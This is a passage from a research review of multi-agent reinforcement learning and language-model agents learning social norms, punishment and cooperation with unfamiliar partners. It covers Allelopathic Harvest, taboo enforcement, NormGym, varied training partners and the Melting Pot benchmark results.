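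The agent receives a bonus $\alpha$ for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would, and a penalty $\beta$ for punishing at other times. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.4. An agent that never punishes receives no penalty. The policy's inputs include the current image and the classifier's yes-or-no prediction.

Agents obey the norm to avoid losses, not because this term rewards obedience itself. A zap freezes an agent and can take away points. Once the others zap free riders more than planters, planting becomes the safer choice, and each agent can learn this from its own rewards.

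This arrangement would handicap a newcomer. The classifier classifies the scene in front of the agent, so the agent cannot directly use it to check its own next action. Even with a perfect classifier, a newcomer would know only whom to zap and would still have to learn what to avoid by being zapped.

### One decision in Allelopathic Harvest

Vinitsky and colleagues' version of *Allelopathic Harvest* differs slightly from the 2022 one. When an avatar eats, it turns grey with a probability equal to the share of the field that is not the dominant colour. In a field that is 60% red, the chance is 40%. The researchers added this rule because agents in a nearly uniform field had few berries left to replant, and other agents mistook them for free riders.

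Suppose the field is 60% red, the group has begun to zap grey avatars more than others, and an agent that prefers green comes up behind a grey one. Its classifier takes the image and returns 0.76, which is a verdict to punish. The policy then uses the verdict and the current image to pick an action. Zapping the grey avatar freezes it and gives the agent a reward of 0.2. If a ripe green berry is within reach, eating it gives a reward of 2, so the agent has a stronger reason to eat. Zapping first could still make sense if it stops the grey avatar from taking the berry. If the avatar were red and the classifier returned 0.3, the agent would lose 0.4 for zapping it.

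Whatever the agent does goes into the record as a new entry. All sixteen agents can then train their classifiers on it, so a zap here slightly raises each agent's estimate of how likely the group is to punish grey avatars.

The agent must also decide what to plant. It prefers green, but planting green would turn its avatar green. If the group zaps green avatars more than red ones, the agent risks being frozen and losing 10 points. Planting red makes it look like it follows the group's norm. Over many episodes, it can learn to plant red despite preferring green, even if it never learns that a uniform field ripens faster.

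### What happened in two games

Vinitsky and colleagues ran CNM groups 20 times in *Allelopathic Harvest* and 10 times in *Clean Up with Startup Problem*. In the second game, the river has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other. Cleaning both equally is no better than not cleaning at all. The players have to agree on which kind to remove and get enough of them to do it. For comparison, the researchers trained groups with the same learning algorithm but without the classifier's bonus and penalty.

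CNM groups earned a higher collective return in both games. Collective return is the group's total reward from the game, minus losses from zaps and excluding the artificial bonuses and penalties. In *Allelopathic Harvest* the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and in the other game the groups settled on one kind of pollution to clean. Individual runs varied widely.

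CNM agents zapped about as often as the comparison agents in *Allelopathic Harvest* and more often in the cleaning game, so less fighting does not explain why their groups earned more. CNM did change whom the agents zapped. The researchers estimated how likely an avatar of each colour was to be zapped, and found that CNM strengthened the pressure to conform. Agents were more likely to be zapped if they ate without planting, or planted the second most common colour, than if they planted the dominant one.

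#### How accidents become norms

Early in training, agents act almost at random, and by chance a group will plant slightly more of one colour or zap some avatars slightly more than others. The classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus makes agents repeat it, which strengthens the pattern in the record. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It helps a group overcome the start-up problem, where nobody gains by working towards a goal that too few others support, and it later discourages free riding. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, most of the change in planting came in the first 100 million steps of training. After that, one run fell back into free riding and a few others shifted slightly.

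The same process can make a poor choice permanent. Several *Allelopathic Harvest* groups settled on blue, which none of the sixteen agents prefers. A berry is worth 1 to every agent in an all-blue field and an average of 1.5 in an all-red or all-green one, so, assuming equal harvests, the blue groups earned about a third less than they could have. They were still better off than with no convention, because a field of any single colour yields more berries than a mixed one.

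The blue fields are the clearest case where the two social motives would lead to different behaviour. A group of reward-sharing agents would have a reason to replant, whereas CNM agents learn to punish whoever tries. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms can be just as arbitrary, so a social scientist may want a model that reproduces them. They accept that in some games CNM might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that enforcing any norm takes effort that could go into something else. A single newcomer does best to plant the local colour anyway, so for it the blue norm is less of an objection to learning what the group approves of.

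#### Agents that learned together

These results do not show that CNM agents can join a group of strangers, because the researchers tested the agents with the same companions they had learned with. Every member trained on the same record and received the same bonus for punishing in line with it. Strangers might lack that bonus, or zap only to get at berries. An agent that moved from a red group to a green one would also bring a classifier that was trained on the red group's sanctions and frozen partway through training.

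CNM can also learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible sign, because its classifier receives one image at a time. Vinitsky and colleagues took the classifier's high accuracy as a sign that the early patterns were simple, such as zapping a certain colour or zapping anyone close to a visible berry. Zapping near berries is probably closer to competition than to a social norm, but the classifier would treat it as a norm.

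### Learning only from sanctions an agent has seen

A newcomer usually has no record of past sanctions and must rely on those it witnesses. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this condition in ten runs of *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, where each agent trained its classifier only on the sanctions it had observed directly. These groups earned more than groups without CNM but less than groups with the full public record.

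The researchers suggest that each agent had too few examples and so learned a less accurate version of the norm. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen agents can produce up to 1,600 sanctioning opportunities in 100 steps, but at most 100 of these can be any one agent's own.

The test supports the view that local sanctions are worth learning from. Learning from them is harder for a newcomer in that it may have only a single episode in which to collect examples, while the agents in the test had a full course of training. But it may also be easier, because an established group probably punishes more consistently than a group whose members are still acting at random.

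An established group may also punish very little, because its members have stopped breaking the rules. A newcomer then has few sanctions to observe and must learn from what people do and avoid doing. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) inferred norms from behaviour alone, without any sanctions.

### Practice in punishing

CNM agents must learn what the group punishes while also learning how to punish and how to avoid punishment. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) separated these tasks by fixing the rules in advance and studying only how agents learned to enforce and obey them.

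The agents trained in populations of 12, with eight playing in each episode. They ate berries worth 4 points each, and there were enough for everyone. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate a berry of that colour, the value of its later berries fell to 1 point. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the drop.

Some populations had no rules, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had that taboo plus a "silly rule" against one harmless berry. Eating a taboo berry marked an agent with a colour that only the other agents could see. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 35 points from its target. The shooter gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not.

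Punishing a marked agent therefore lowered the group's total score by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats, so the punishment produces a net gain if it prevents one later poisoning in which the agent would have eaten at least seven berries.

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with either set of rules did, and after the early stages of training they earned more as a group than agents without rules, even counting the reward lost to punishment. More surprisingly, the groups with the extra, pointless taboo earned the most for part of training. When training was divided into ten periods, the 15 populations with two taboos had higher collective returns than the 15 with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The advantage in the fourth and fifth remained statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons.

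Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only after that began to avoid taboo berries. A second taboo led to more marked agents early in training, which gave the others more practice in punishing them. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, whereas complying requires learning to recognise each forbidden berry. Once punishment became quick and reliable, agents could connect it with the berry they had just eaten.

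The evidence for this explanation is good but uneven. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance. The researchers also put each trained agent in a room with a single object for up to 30 steps, with learning turned off. Agents from the two-taboo populations kept further from the poisonous berry and were quicker to shoot a marked agent than those from the one-taboo populations.

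If enforcement skills carry over from rule to rule, an agent that moves to a new group would need to learn only what that group forbids. Köster and colleagues did not test such a move. Their agents faced the same taboos throughout, and even the empty room contained familiar berries and the familiar mark. The mark also made enforcement easy, because an agent could recognise an offender by colour without knowing the rule. CNM has to learn which agents the group regards as offenders, so the two studies cover different skills that a norm-learning agent needs.

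### Newcomers built on language models

Agents built on large language models can take in a new group's behaviour as text or images and respond to it without retraining, so researchers can test them directly as newcomers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *NormGym*, using 50 arbitrary rules in simulated cafés, shops and similar places. A rule might forbid a certain exit or require people to queue in a zigzag. The newcomer has its own errands among five to nine scripted agents, who know the rule. Whenever anyone breaks it, a red X appears on the offender for one step. At least one scripted agent breaks the rule in every learning session so that the newcomer has a violation to observe.

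After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the newcomer's written statement of what it believes the rule is and test it in new episodes where the shortest route always breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes its errands without ever breaking the rule. The table gives results for layouts the newcomer already knew.

| Newcomer | Errands completed | Errands completed with no violation |
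|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Best human performance | 100% | 88.0% |

The human figure uses the best performance seen on each of 25 rules, so a typical person would probably score lower. GPT-5.6 Sol followed most rules once it knew them, so its main difficulty was working them out. What the models learned carried over to other floor plans, and Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of episodes on layouts it had never seen.

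The models' beliefs about the rules improved most after they violated them, less after they saw others violate them, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one session, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must keep more than six squares away from members of other social groups. It watched others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being sanctioned, but gave up the belief only when it was sanctioned itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or about equally on that and on their own mistakes. The models' difficulty in learning from others matters because public sanctions are supposed to be useful largely because bystanders learn from them.

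Wynn and colleagues used a less explicit sanction. Their newcomer joined a group of language-model agents that discussed exam questions and shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Anyone else received "No response." A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to learn the rules, even when it ran on a leading model. Newcomers did better with an added component that compared messages or inferred the rule before editing their replies, but results varied greatly with the kind of rule and the model. *Normative Modules* (2024) had reported success with a similar component in a simpler task, where an agent used criticism to learn which institution's rules its community enforced.

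When the established members also had habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' study copied these along with the real rule, even when doing so was to their disadvantage. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar test by Li and colleagues, who added an unrelated habit to the scripted agents for eight rules the model had followed perfectly. It still followed six of them perfectly and never mistook the habit for the rule. But it had already mastered these rules, and a red X on the offender is much easier to interpret than no reaction.

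Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing ability by fine-tuning a small language model on some rules, then tested it on others of the same general type. The best training, which combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions, raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7%. Even after this training, the model almost never revised its beliefs after observing what happened to others.

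## The case for varied training partners

A third view is that training with many kinds of partner teaches agents to respond to what others do. An agent can do well with one fixed way of acting if its training partners all behave alike, but if they behave differently, it does better by observing each partner before choosing a response. It should then keep doing this with partners it has never met. On this view, the agent's motive matters little and may be entirely selfish.

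### When it pays to observe a partner

Variety gives an agent a reason to observe only if different partners call for different responses. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used three two-player Melting Pot games that differ in this respect. Players collect resources that stand for cooperating or defecting, then meet and earn a reward that depends on what both have collected. With pure choices, a player earns:

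| Game | With a cooperator: cooperate / defect | With a defector: cooperate / defect | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 / 2 | 0 / 2 | Do the same |
| Chicken | 3 / 5 | 2 / 0 | Do the opposite |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Always defect |

Suppose an agent plays Stag hunt ten times with each partner, and half of its partners always cooperate while the rest always defect. If it always cooperates, it earns 40 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector, an average of 20. If it always defects, it also averages 20. If it cooperates once and then copies the partner's last choice, it earns 40 with a cooperator and 18 with a defector, an average of 29.

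If every training partner defected, the same cautious test would earn 18 instead of 20, so the agent would learn to stop testing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more with either of these partners, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart.

### Inferring a partner's type during an episode

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents learn to tell partners apart without a component built for that purpose. They used *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver. The agent had an ordinary recurrent network and could choose whether its partner prepared ingredients or served. Training partners worked at different speeds on the two jobs, and the test partners' speeds came from a different but overlapping set.

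Across five kitchens, agents trained with varied partners outperformed agents trained with a single partner and agents without memory. They were also better at giving each partner the job it did faster. A simple classifier could not read the partner's speeds from the agent's internal state at the start of an episode, but it became more accurate as the agent and partner worked together. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one of opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered. The agent had practised this in training, where about half of the episodes included a change of partner.

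In another experiment, the agents could not see their partners and had to judge each partner's competence from how the work was going. With new partners, agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory.

When the agent could not choose its partner's job, training with varied partners had much less effect on what it remembered. Its internal state then held less information about the partner's speeds than the internal state of an agent trained with only one partner. This is good evidence that agents learn to model partners when they can use what they learn. But the two cooks always had the same goal, so the experiments could not show how such an agent behaves when interests conflict.

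Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, instead built the inference into the agent. After each action $a_t$ by the partner in state $s_t$, the agent updates its belief $b_t(g)$ that the partner is pursuing goal $g$:

$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto b_t(g)\,\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Suppose the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be hunting a stag or a hare. The partner steps towards the stag, which a stag hunter would do with probability 0.8 and a hare hunter with probability 0.3. The agent's belief that its partner is hunting the stag rises from 0.5 to $0.4/(0.4 + 0.15)$, or about 0.73. The agent then samples goals from its beliefs, simulates the results of each action it could take, and favours the actions with the best average result.

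In extended versions of Stag hunt and Chicken, this agent adapted to unseen partners better than several other agents, including one trained on a prosocial reward. It played a few episodes with the same partner, which agents in Melting Pot's tests cannot do. It could also plan ahead by simulation, so its advantage over the prosocial agent does not necessarily come from inferring how its partners behave.

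### Larger populations and unfamiliar partners

Training more agents together is a simple way to add variety. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents in four games. They then grouped agents from separately trained populations on a map that both populations had trained on. To measure variety, they estimated how likely two members of a population were to choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game.

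Agents trained in larger populations did better with unfamiliar agents in only two of four games. In *Overcooked*, they earned more. In *Capture the Flag*, a contest between teams of two, a chess-style skill rating rose from 751 for populations of one to 936 for two and 1,123 for eight. Doubling the population to sixteen added only 22 points. Population size made no measurable difference in *Traffic Navigation*, where eight players try to reach their goals without colliding, or in *HarvestPatch*.

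*HarvestPatch* was the only mixed-motive game of the four, so this result counts against the third view in the setting most relevant to this report. One possible reason is that selfish agents overpick in much the same way whatever the size of their population, which leaves a newcomer little to adapt to. The researchers caution that different actions can lead to the same outcome, so their measure may overstate differences in strategy. The test was also fairly easy, because the strangers had learned by the same method as the agents being tested.

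In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that two common training methods produced too little variety among partners in *Overcooked*, nearly all of which specialised in fetching onions. Agents trained with these partners seldom had to fetch onions themselves, and almost never put one in the pot when a new partner left that job to them.

The researchers therefore had a language model describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each. They trained agents with one to eight of these programs as partners, keeping the total amount of training the same, and tested the agents with four scripted partners they had designed separately. Every agent trained with only one or two partners failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more training partners, the average reward with the most difficult test partner rose to as much as 39.

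In the main comparison, agents trained this way scored an average of 31.2 with their most difficult partner, against 11.2 for the best rival method. But the standard deviation across five runs was 44.6, so the method was unreliable. All four games in the study, including *Overcooked*, also gave both players the same reward.

### Social value orientation as a source of variety

The view that variety matters most overlaps with the case for outcome rewards, because social value orientation can produce varied partners. Agents with different target angles learn to treat others differently, so an agent that trains among them meets both generous and selfish partners. McKee and colleagues (2021) confirmed that mixed targets made populations in *HarvestPatch* more varied, while giving every member the same target did not. They did not test whether agents trained in the mixed populations did better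 with strangers.

McKee and colleagues argued in their 2020 study that mixed populations learn more general policies. For each game, they trained 80 mixed populations, with average targets from 15° to 75°, and compared them with the 12 uniform ones. In *HarvestPatch*, the median return was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In *Cleanup*, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. The specialists in uniform altruistic populations kept to their roles however the group changed, which fits the idea that training with uniform partners produces fixed policies.

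But the researchers only inferred that the policies were more general and did not test them with strangers. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of the average target, because the mixed populations had different averages from most of the uniform ones. At 45°, the only average that both kinds shared, mixed populations had a group return of 764 in *HarvestPatch* and uniform ones had 666, a difference well within the variation between runs. In *Cleanup*, both earned almost nothing at that average. The mixed populations that did best in *Cleanup*, with a return of 1,939, had an average target of 75°, which no uniform population shared.

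Each agent in those populations also had its own social motive. Madhushani and colleagues separated an agent's motive from its partners'. They trained four bots with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, where a negative target means preferring others to earn less. They then froze the bots and trained a selfish agent to do as well as possible with them. For comparison, they trained another selfish agent with selfish bots.

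Both agents then took zero-shot tests with Melting Pot's held-out bots. The researchers also used *Externality Mushrooms*, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward the player who eats them and others reward everyone else, and added a fifth bot with a target of 90°. The table gives the agents' scores on Melting Pot's usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Game | Trained with mixed targets | Trained with selfish bots |
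|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| *Externality Mushrooms* | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Mixed targets brought a small gain in *Stag Hunt*, made almost no difference in *Externality Mushrooms* and lowered the score in the other two games. When the researchers added earlier, less skilled versions of each bot to the training partners, selfish bots were the better partners in all four games. In *Externality Mushrooms*, adding these versions raised the score of the agent trained with selfish bots from 0.612 to 0.846, so varying the partners' skill helped far more in that game than varying their motives.

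The agents' behaviour partly explains this. In Stag hunt, the agent trained with mixed bots learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly defect with defectors. In the Prisoner's dilemma, each mixed bot had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what its partner did. Training partners like these give an agent no reason to cooperate, even though they differ from one another, because they never respond to what it does. The agent therefore learned always to defect, which does poorly with the many test bots that repay cooperation, such as one that copies its partner's last choice.

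### Selfish agents that learn to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that training with responsive partners can lead selfish agents to cooperate even in a Prisoner's dilemma. Each episode had 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. An agent played half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with a simple program that chose each move based on the previous round, using randomly drawn probabilities. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

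The learning agents learned to cooperate with one another under both algorithms the researchers tried. When the researchers removed the simple programs as partners, the agents ended up defecting. They also ended up defecting when the programs stayed but the agents received a description of each partner at the start. Cooperation therefore required both varied partners and agents that had to work out for themselves whom they were facing.

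Weis and colleagues traced the cause by training agents in stages. An agent that had practised with the simple programs learned to identify a partner and adapt to it within the episode, without any change to its network's weights. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means taking more than an equal share while making it worthwhile for the other to keep cooperating. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. With one of the two algorithms, some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

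This is the best evidence here that selfish agents can learn to cooperate by training with varied partners. It is weaker evidence about how they perform with strangers, because the simple programs, though new in each episode, came from the same range as in training, and the cooperation arose between learning agents that had trained together.

### Choosing the right partners

An agent's training partners determine which strangers it will be ready for. *CooT* (2025) compared the populations of training and test partners in one *Overcooked* kitchen. Agents trained to suit one partner did well with that partner but badly with those from the other population. Although the designers had varied the training partners, those partners resembled the test partners less than a player acting at random did. On a standard measure of the difference between two sets of action probabilities, the training partners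 were 0.331 away from the test partners, and the random player was 0.298 away.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that agents trained with two standard population methods did worse when a different procedure generated the test partners. Agents trained with partners that had humanlike limits on perception and movement showed no drop in performance. A planned study will test whether they also work better with people.

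One response is to generate a wider range of partners, as Teiletche and colleagues did with a language model. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes another method, which samples a new simulated partner for each episode from a model meant to cover the ways people play.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, changed how often the agent meets each partner. They varied the partners' concern for others and aversion to losses, another use of social motives to create variety. Training usually maximises an agent's average return over its partners, which can hide failure with a few of them. Villin and colleagues instead sought the policy $\pi$ that does best when the mix of partners $\beta$ is as unfavourable as possible:

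$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\beta}\; U(\pi,\beta)$$

Here $U$ is the agent's expected return. Suppose one policy earns 10 with partner A and 0 with partner B, while another earns 6 with both. If nine in ten training partners are like A, the first policy averages 9 and looks better. The second is better under the minimax rule because its lowest return is 6 rather than 0. A variant minimises the gap between what the agent earns and what it could have earned, which keeps partners with whom no agent can do well from dominating training.

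The resulting agents were more robust than those trained by standard methods, including when they played a Melting Pot cooking game with unseen partners. The basic guarantee covers every mix of the training partners but does not cover a stranger unlike any of them.

Another view is that designers should vary the environment instead of the training partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), a single policy trained by playing with itself across a huge range of generated *Overcooked* kitchens. It worked better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by the usual methods of varying partners, and people found it more cooperative. Because a routine that suits one kitchen is of little use in the next, this training may push an agent to learn general habits of working together. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI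 Coordination* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a population of agents across many kitchens and then training a new agent with that population.

### Reading partners in order to exploit them

A selfish agent that reads its partners well can also recognise which ones are easy to exploit. In Chicken, the agents that Madhushani and colleagues trained with mixed bots defected almost every time they met a bot that always cooperated. With pure choices, defecting instead of cooperating lowers the bot's reward from 3 to 2 but raises the agent's from 3 to 5, which counts as a success when agents are scored by focal return.

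The extortion that Weis and colleagues observed looks more deliberate. With one algorithm, the extorting agent earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Given the game's rewards, its partner can have earned no more than about 0.5. Their answer is that agents end up cooperating when they can extort each other. This protects a stranger that can extort in return, but one that only adapts is in the same position as the frozen agent that lost out.

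Defenders of this approach can reply that agents with a fixed habit of generosity can themselves be exploited. Huang and colleagues raise this problem for prosocial rewards, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a reason for an agent to stop cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has a related aim. Its agent learns only from its own reward, predicts how its partner will respond to each action, and uses these predictions to encourage cooperation. Such methods protect the agent from exploitation, but they give it no reason to avoid exploiting a partner who is too trusting.

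Withdrawing cooperation also carries a risk when both sides do it. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), an agent sometimes mistook a partner's accidental defection for hostility and retaliated. If the partner also inferred intentions, it correctly recognised the retaliation as hostile and retaliated too, and cooperation could collapse. The damage was temporary when the partner only copied the agent's last move.

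Designers could combine varied partners with a prosocial reward, which would remove some of the incentive to exploit partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting on a cooperator lowers the pair's total reward from 6 to 5, so a reward-sharing agent would have reason to cooperate. In Chicken, defecting on a cooperator raises the total from 6 to 7, so a reward-sharing agent would exploit a trusting partner, as a selfish agent does.

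## Do prosocial agents hold up among strangers?

The largest tests of reward sharing among strangers are the baseline results DeepMind published with the two versions of Melting Pot in 2021 and 2022. In both, reward-sharing agents scored lower overall than selfish ones. The gap varied greatly between games, and part of it appeared before the agents had met any strangers. Neither benchmark included inequity-averse agents or agents with a social value orientation, so the results apply directly only to reward sharing.

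### The 2021 results

Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose methods, while OPRE is designed for games with several players and learns a set of broad responses to the other players' behaviour. For each game, they trained one population with each algorithm, for a billion steps per agent. They also trained a reward-sharing version of each algorithm, except in the four purely competitive games, where the group's average reward is always zero.

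The table gives the average reward per focal player for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall score.

| Game | Other players | Selfish | Reward-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clean Up* (7 players) | Training partners only | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| | Three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| *Commons Harvest: Open* (16 players) | Training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| | Two greedy visitors | 16.2 | 24.5 |
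| | Six greedy visitors | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (8 players) | Training partners only | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| | Two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| | Seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Stag hunt (8 players) | Training partners only | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| | Seven stag hunters | 29.8 | 18.1 |
| | Seven hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. A3C and OPRE showed much the same pattern, however.

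Reward sharing succeeded most clearly in *Clean Up*. Selfish agents never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing in training. In the scenario with three free riders, four reward-sharing agents earned an average of 28.4 with V-MPO, 18.7 with OPRE and 3.5 with A3C. The selfish versions of all three earned 0.0, and so did the exploiter, although it had trained on that scenario. The free riders took advantage of the agents that cleaned, but refusing to clean would have left everyone without apples.

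A return of 28.4 is still only 15% of what the same population earned in training. Some loss was unavoidable with three players who never cleaned. But the average return was even lower, at 13.5, when copies of a single policy filled all seven places, with no strangers present. The population probably relied on a division of labour between cleaners and eaters, which broke down when the testers changed the mix of players.

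In *Commons Harvest: Open*, the visitors picked too many apples and often zapped other players. Reward-sharing agents earned about four times as much as selfish ones when they played among themselves, but lost most of this lead with two visitors and all of it with six. Selfish agents earned about 16 in every case. Greedy visitors made little difference to them because they stripped the orchard themselves. In the training game, even a group acting at random earned more than the selfish agents, about 30 per player.

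### Failures that began in training

Leibo and colleagues give several reasons why reward-sharing agents score low. When these agents train together, they learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them at test time. Sharing rewards can also lead to the unclear credit and lazy agents described earlier.

The training scores help tell these causes apart. In four games, all three reward-sharing versions scored lower than their selfish counterparts even among familiar partners. The worst case was *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, in which players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running. Selfish OPRE agents scored 237.9 in training, while reward-sharing OPRE agents scored 5.1. The reward-sharing agents had not learned the task, so experience with defectors would not have fixed this. Unclear credit and laziness are more plausible causes, since an agent in this game receives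 the same reward whether it moved the right molecule or stood still.

In five other games, including *Clean Up*, *Commons Harvest: Open* and the Prisoner's dilemma, all three reward-sharing versions earned more than the selfish ones in training. When these agents then do badly in a scenario, the strangers are more likely to be the cause. An overall average combines failures in training with failures among strangers, so it is a poor measure of how well the prosocial motive carries over to new partners.

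### Losses without any defectors

The researchers cite Stag hunt as a case where defectors exploit reward-sharing agents. The scores with hare hunters fit this account. Reward-sharing V-MPO agents earned 3.7, not far above the 1.3 a random agent earned, while selfish agents earned 20.8.

But reward-sharing agents also did worse than selfish ones when all seven strangers hunted stag, the most cooperative choice in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their return fell from 18.6 with their training partners to 6.0 with seven bots that almost always cooperated. Exploitation cannot explain these losses among cooperators. The researchers' other example, Bach or Stravinsky, has no defectors either, as its strangers insist on one of two meeting points.

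Another possible cause is the rule that decides who leaves the game after an encounter. An encounter begins when one player zaps another, and the player who earns less from it then leaves for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If both earn the same, the player who was zapped leaves. Two cooperators always earn the same, so the one who zaps first stays in play and can meet others. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to zap first, but a reward-sharing agent has little reason to care which player leaves, because the group's average reward is much the same either way. Among strangers who are quick to zap, the reward-sharing agent would spend much of the episode out of play.

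This explanation is an inference from the rules, and Leibo and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, part of the loss came from the agents' lack of self-interest in a contest over turns, not from their willingness to cooperate.

### What the main score leaves out

The way focal return is defined also puts reward-sharing agents at a disadvantage. In an eight-player game, such an agent trains on the average reward of all eight players, so its own reward counts for one eighth. When it visits seven strangers, its score depends only on its own reward, not on what the others gain from it.

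Selfish agents gain from the same rule. In the 2021 version of the Prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, while a defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Selfish V-MPO agents earned 21.3 among seven cooperators, and the exploiter earned 55.7. In another scenario, one focal agent joined seven bots. Each bot cooperated until its partners had defected on it twice, then defected on everyone for the rest of the episode. Selfish agents earned 33 to 52 there, depending on the algorithm, and reward-sharing agents earned 7 to 10. The selfish agents' low training scores suggest that they defected routinely, so they probably earned this by defecting on the bots until the group stopped cooperating.

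Background returns give a more favourable picture of reward sharing. As mentioned earlier, the strangers usually earned more alongside reward-sharing agents. Leibo and colleagues also measured how evenly the $m$ background agents' rewards were spread:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|r_i - r_j|}{2m\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the total reward of background agent $i$, with negative totals counted as zero. The measure is 1 when all agents earn the same. If four agents earn 6, 2, 2 and 2, it is 0.75.

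Reward-sharing agents usually did not make the strangers' rewards less equal. The main exception was Chicken, where they greatly increased the bots' average reward but made their rewards slightly less equal. The researchers suggest this happened because some bots found a yielding partner to exploit and others did not. A higher background return does not always indicate healthy cooperation, since it includes whatever defectors take from agents that keep giving.

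### The 2022 results

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the enlarged suite and trained three populations per algorithm instead of one. Each agent again trained for a billion steps. They renamed A3C the Actor-Critic Baseline (ACB) and added a component that rescales rewards, so that the same training settings could work for games with very different scores. ACB had the best average score, followed by V-MPO and OPRE.

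Reward-sharing agents again did worse overall, but in *Clean Up* they were again the only ones to do significantly better than random play. This time they also had the best scores in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and in the *Open* and *Partnership* versions of *Commons Harvest*.

The results for the Prisoner's dilemma and Stag hunt are surprising because reward-sharing agents had done badly as visitors in both games a year earlier. The new component cannot be the whole explanation, because V-MPO already had it in 2021. The researchers had also changed the scenarios and retuned the algorithms, partly to increase the group's total reward in training. Their summary averages all of a game's scenarios, which may hide large losses in some of them. The ranking of the two motives therefore depends not only on the game but also on the learning algorithm and on which strangers the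 testers choose.

Both benchmark papers conclude that an agent would need to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation. A reward-sharing agent could learn some of this balance from wider experience, but part of it conflicts with the reward the agent is trained to maximize.

### Inexperience or motive?

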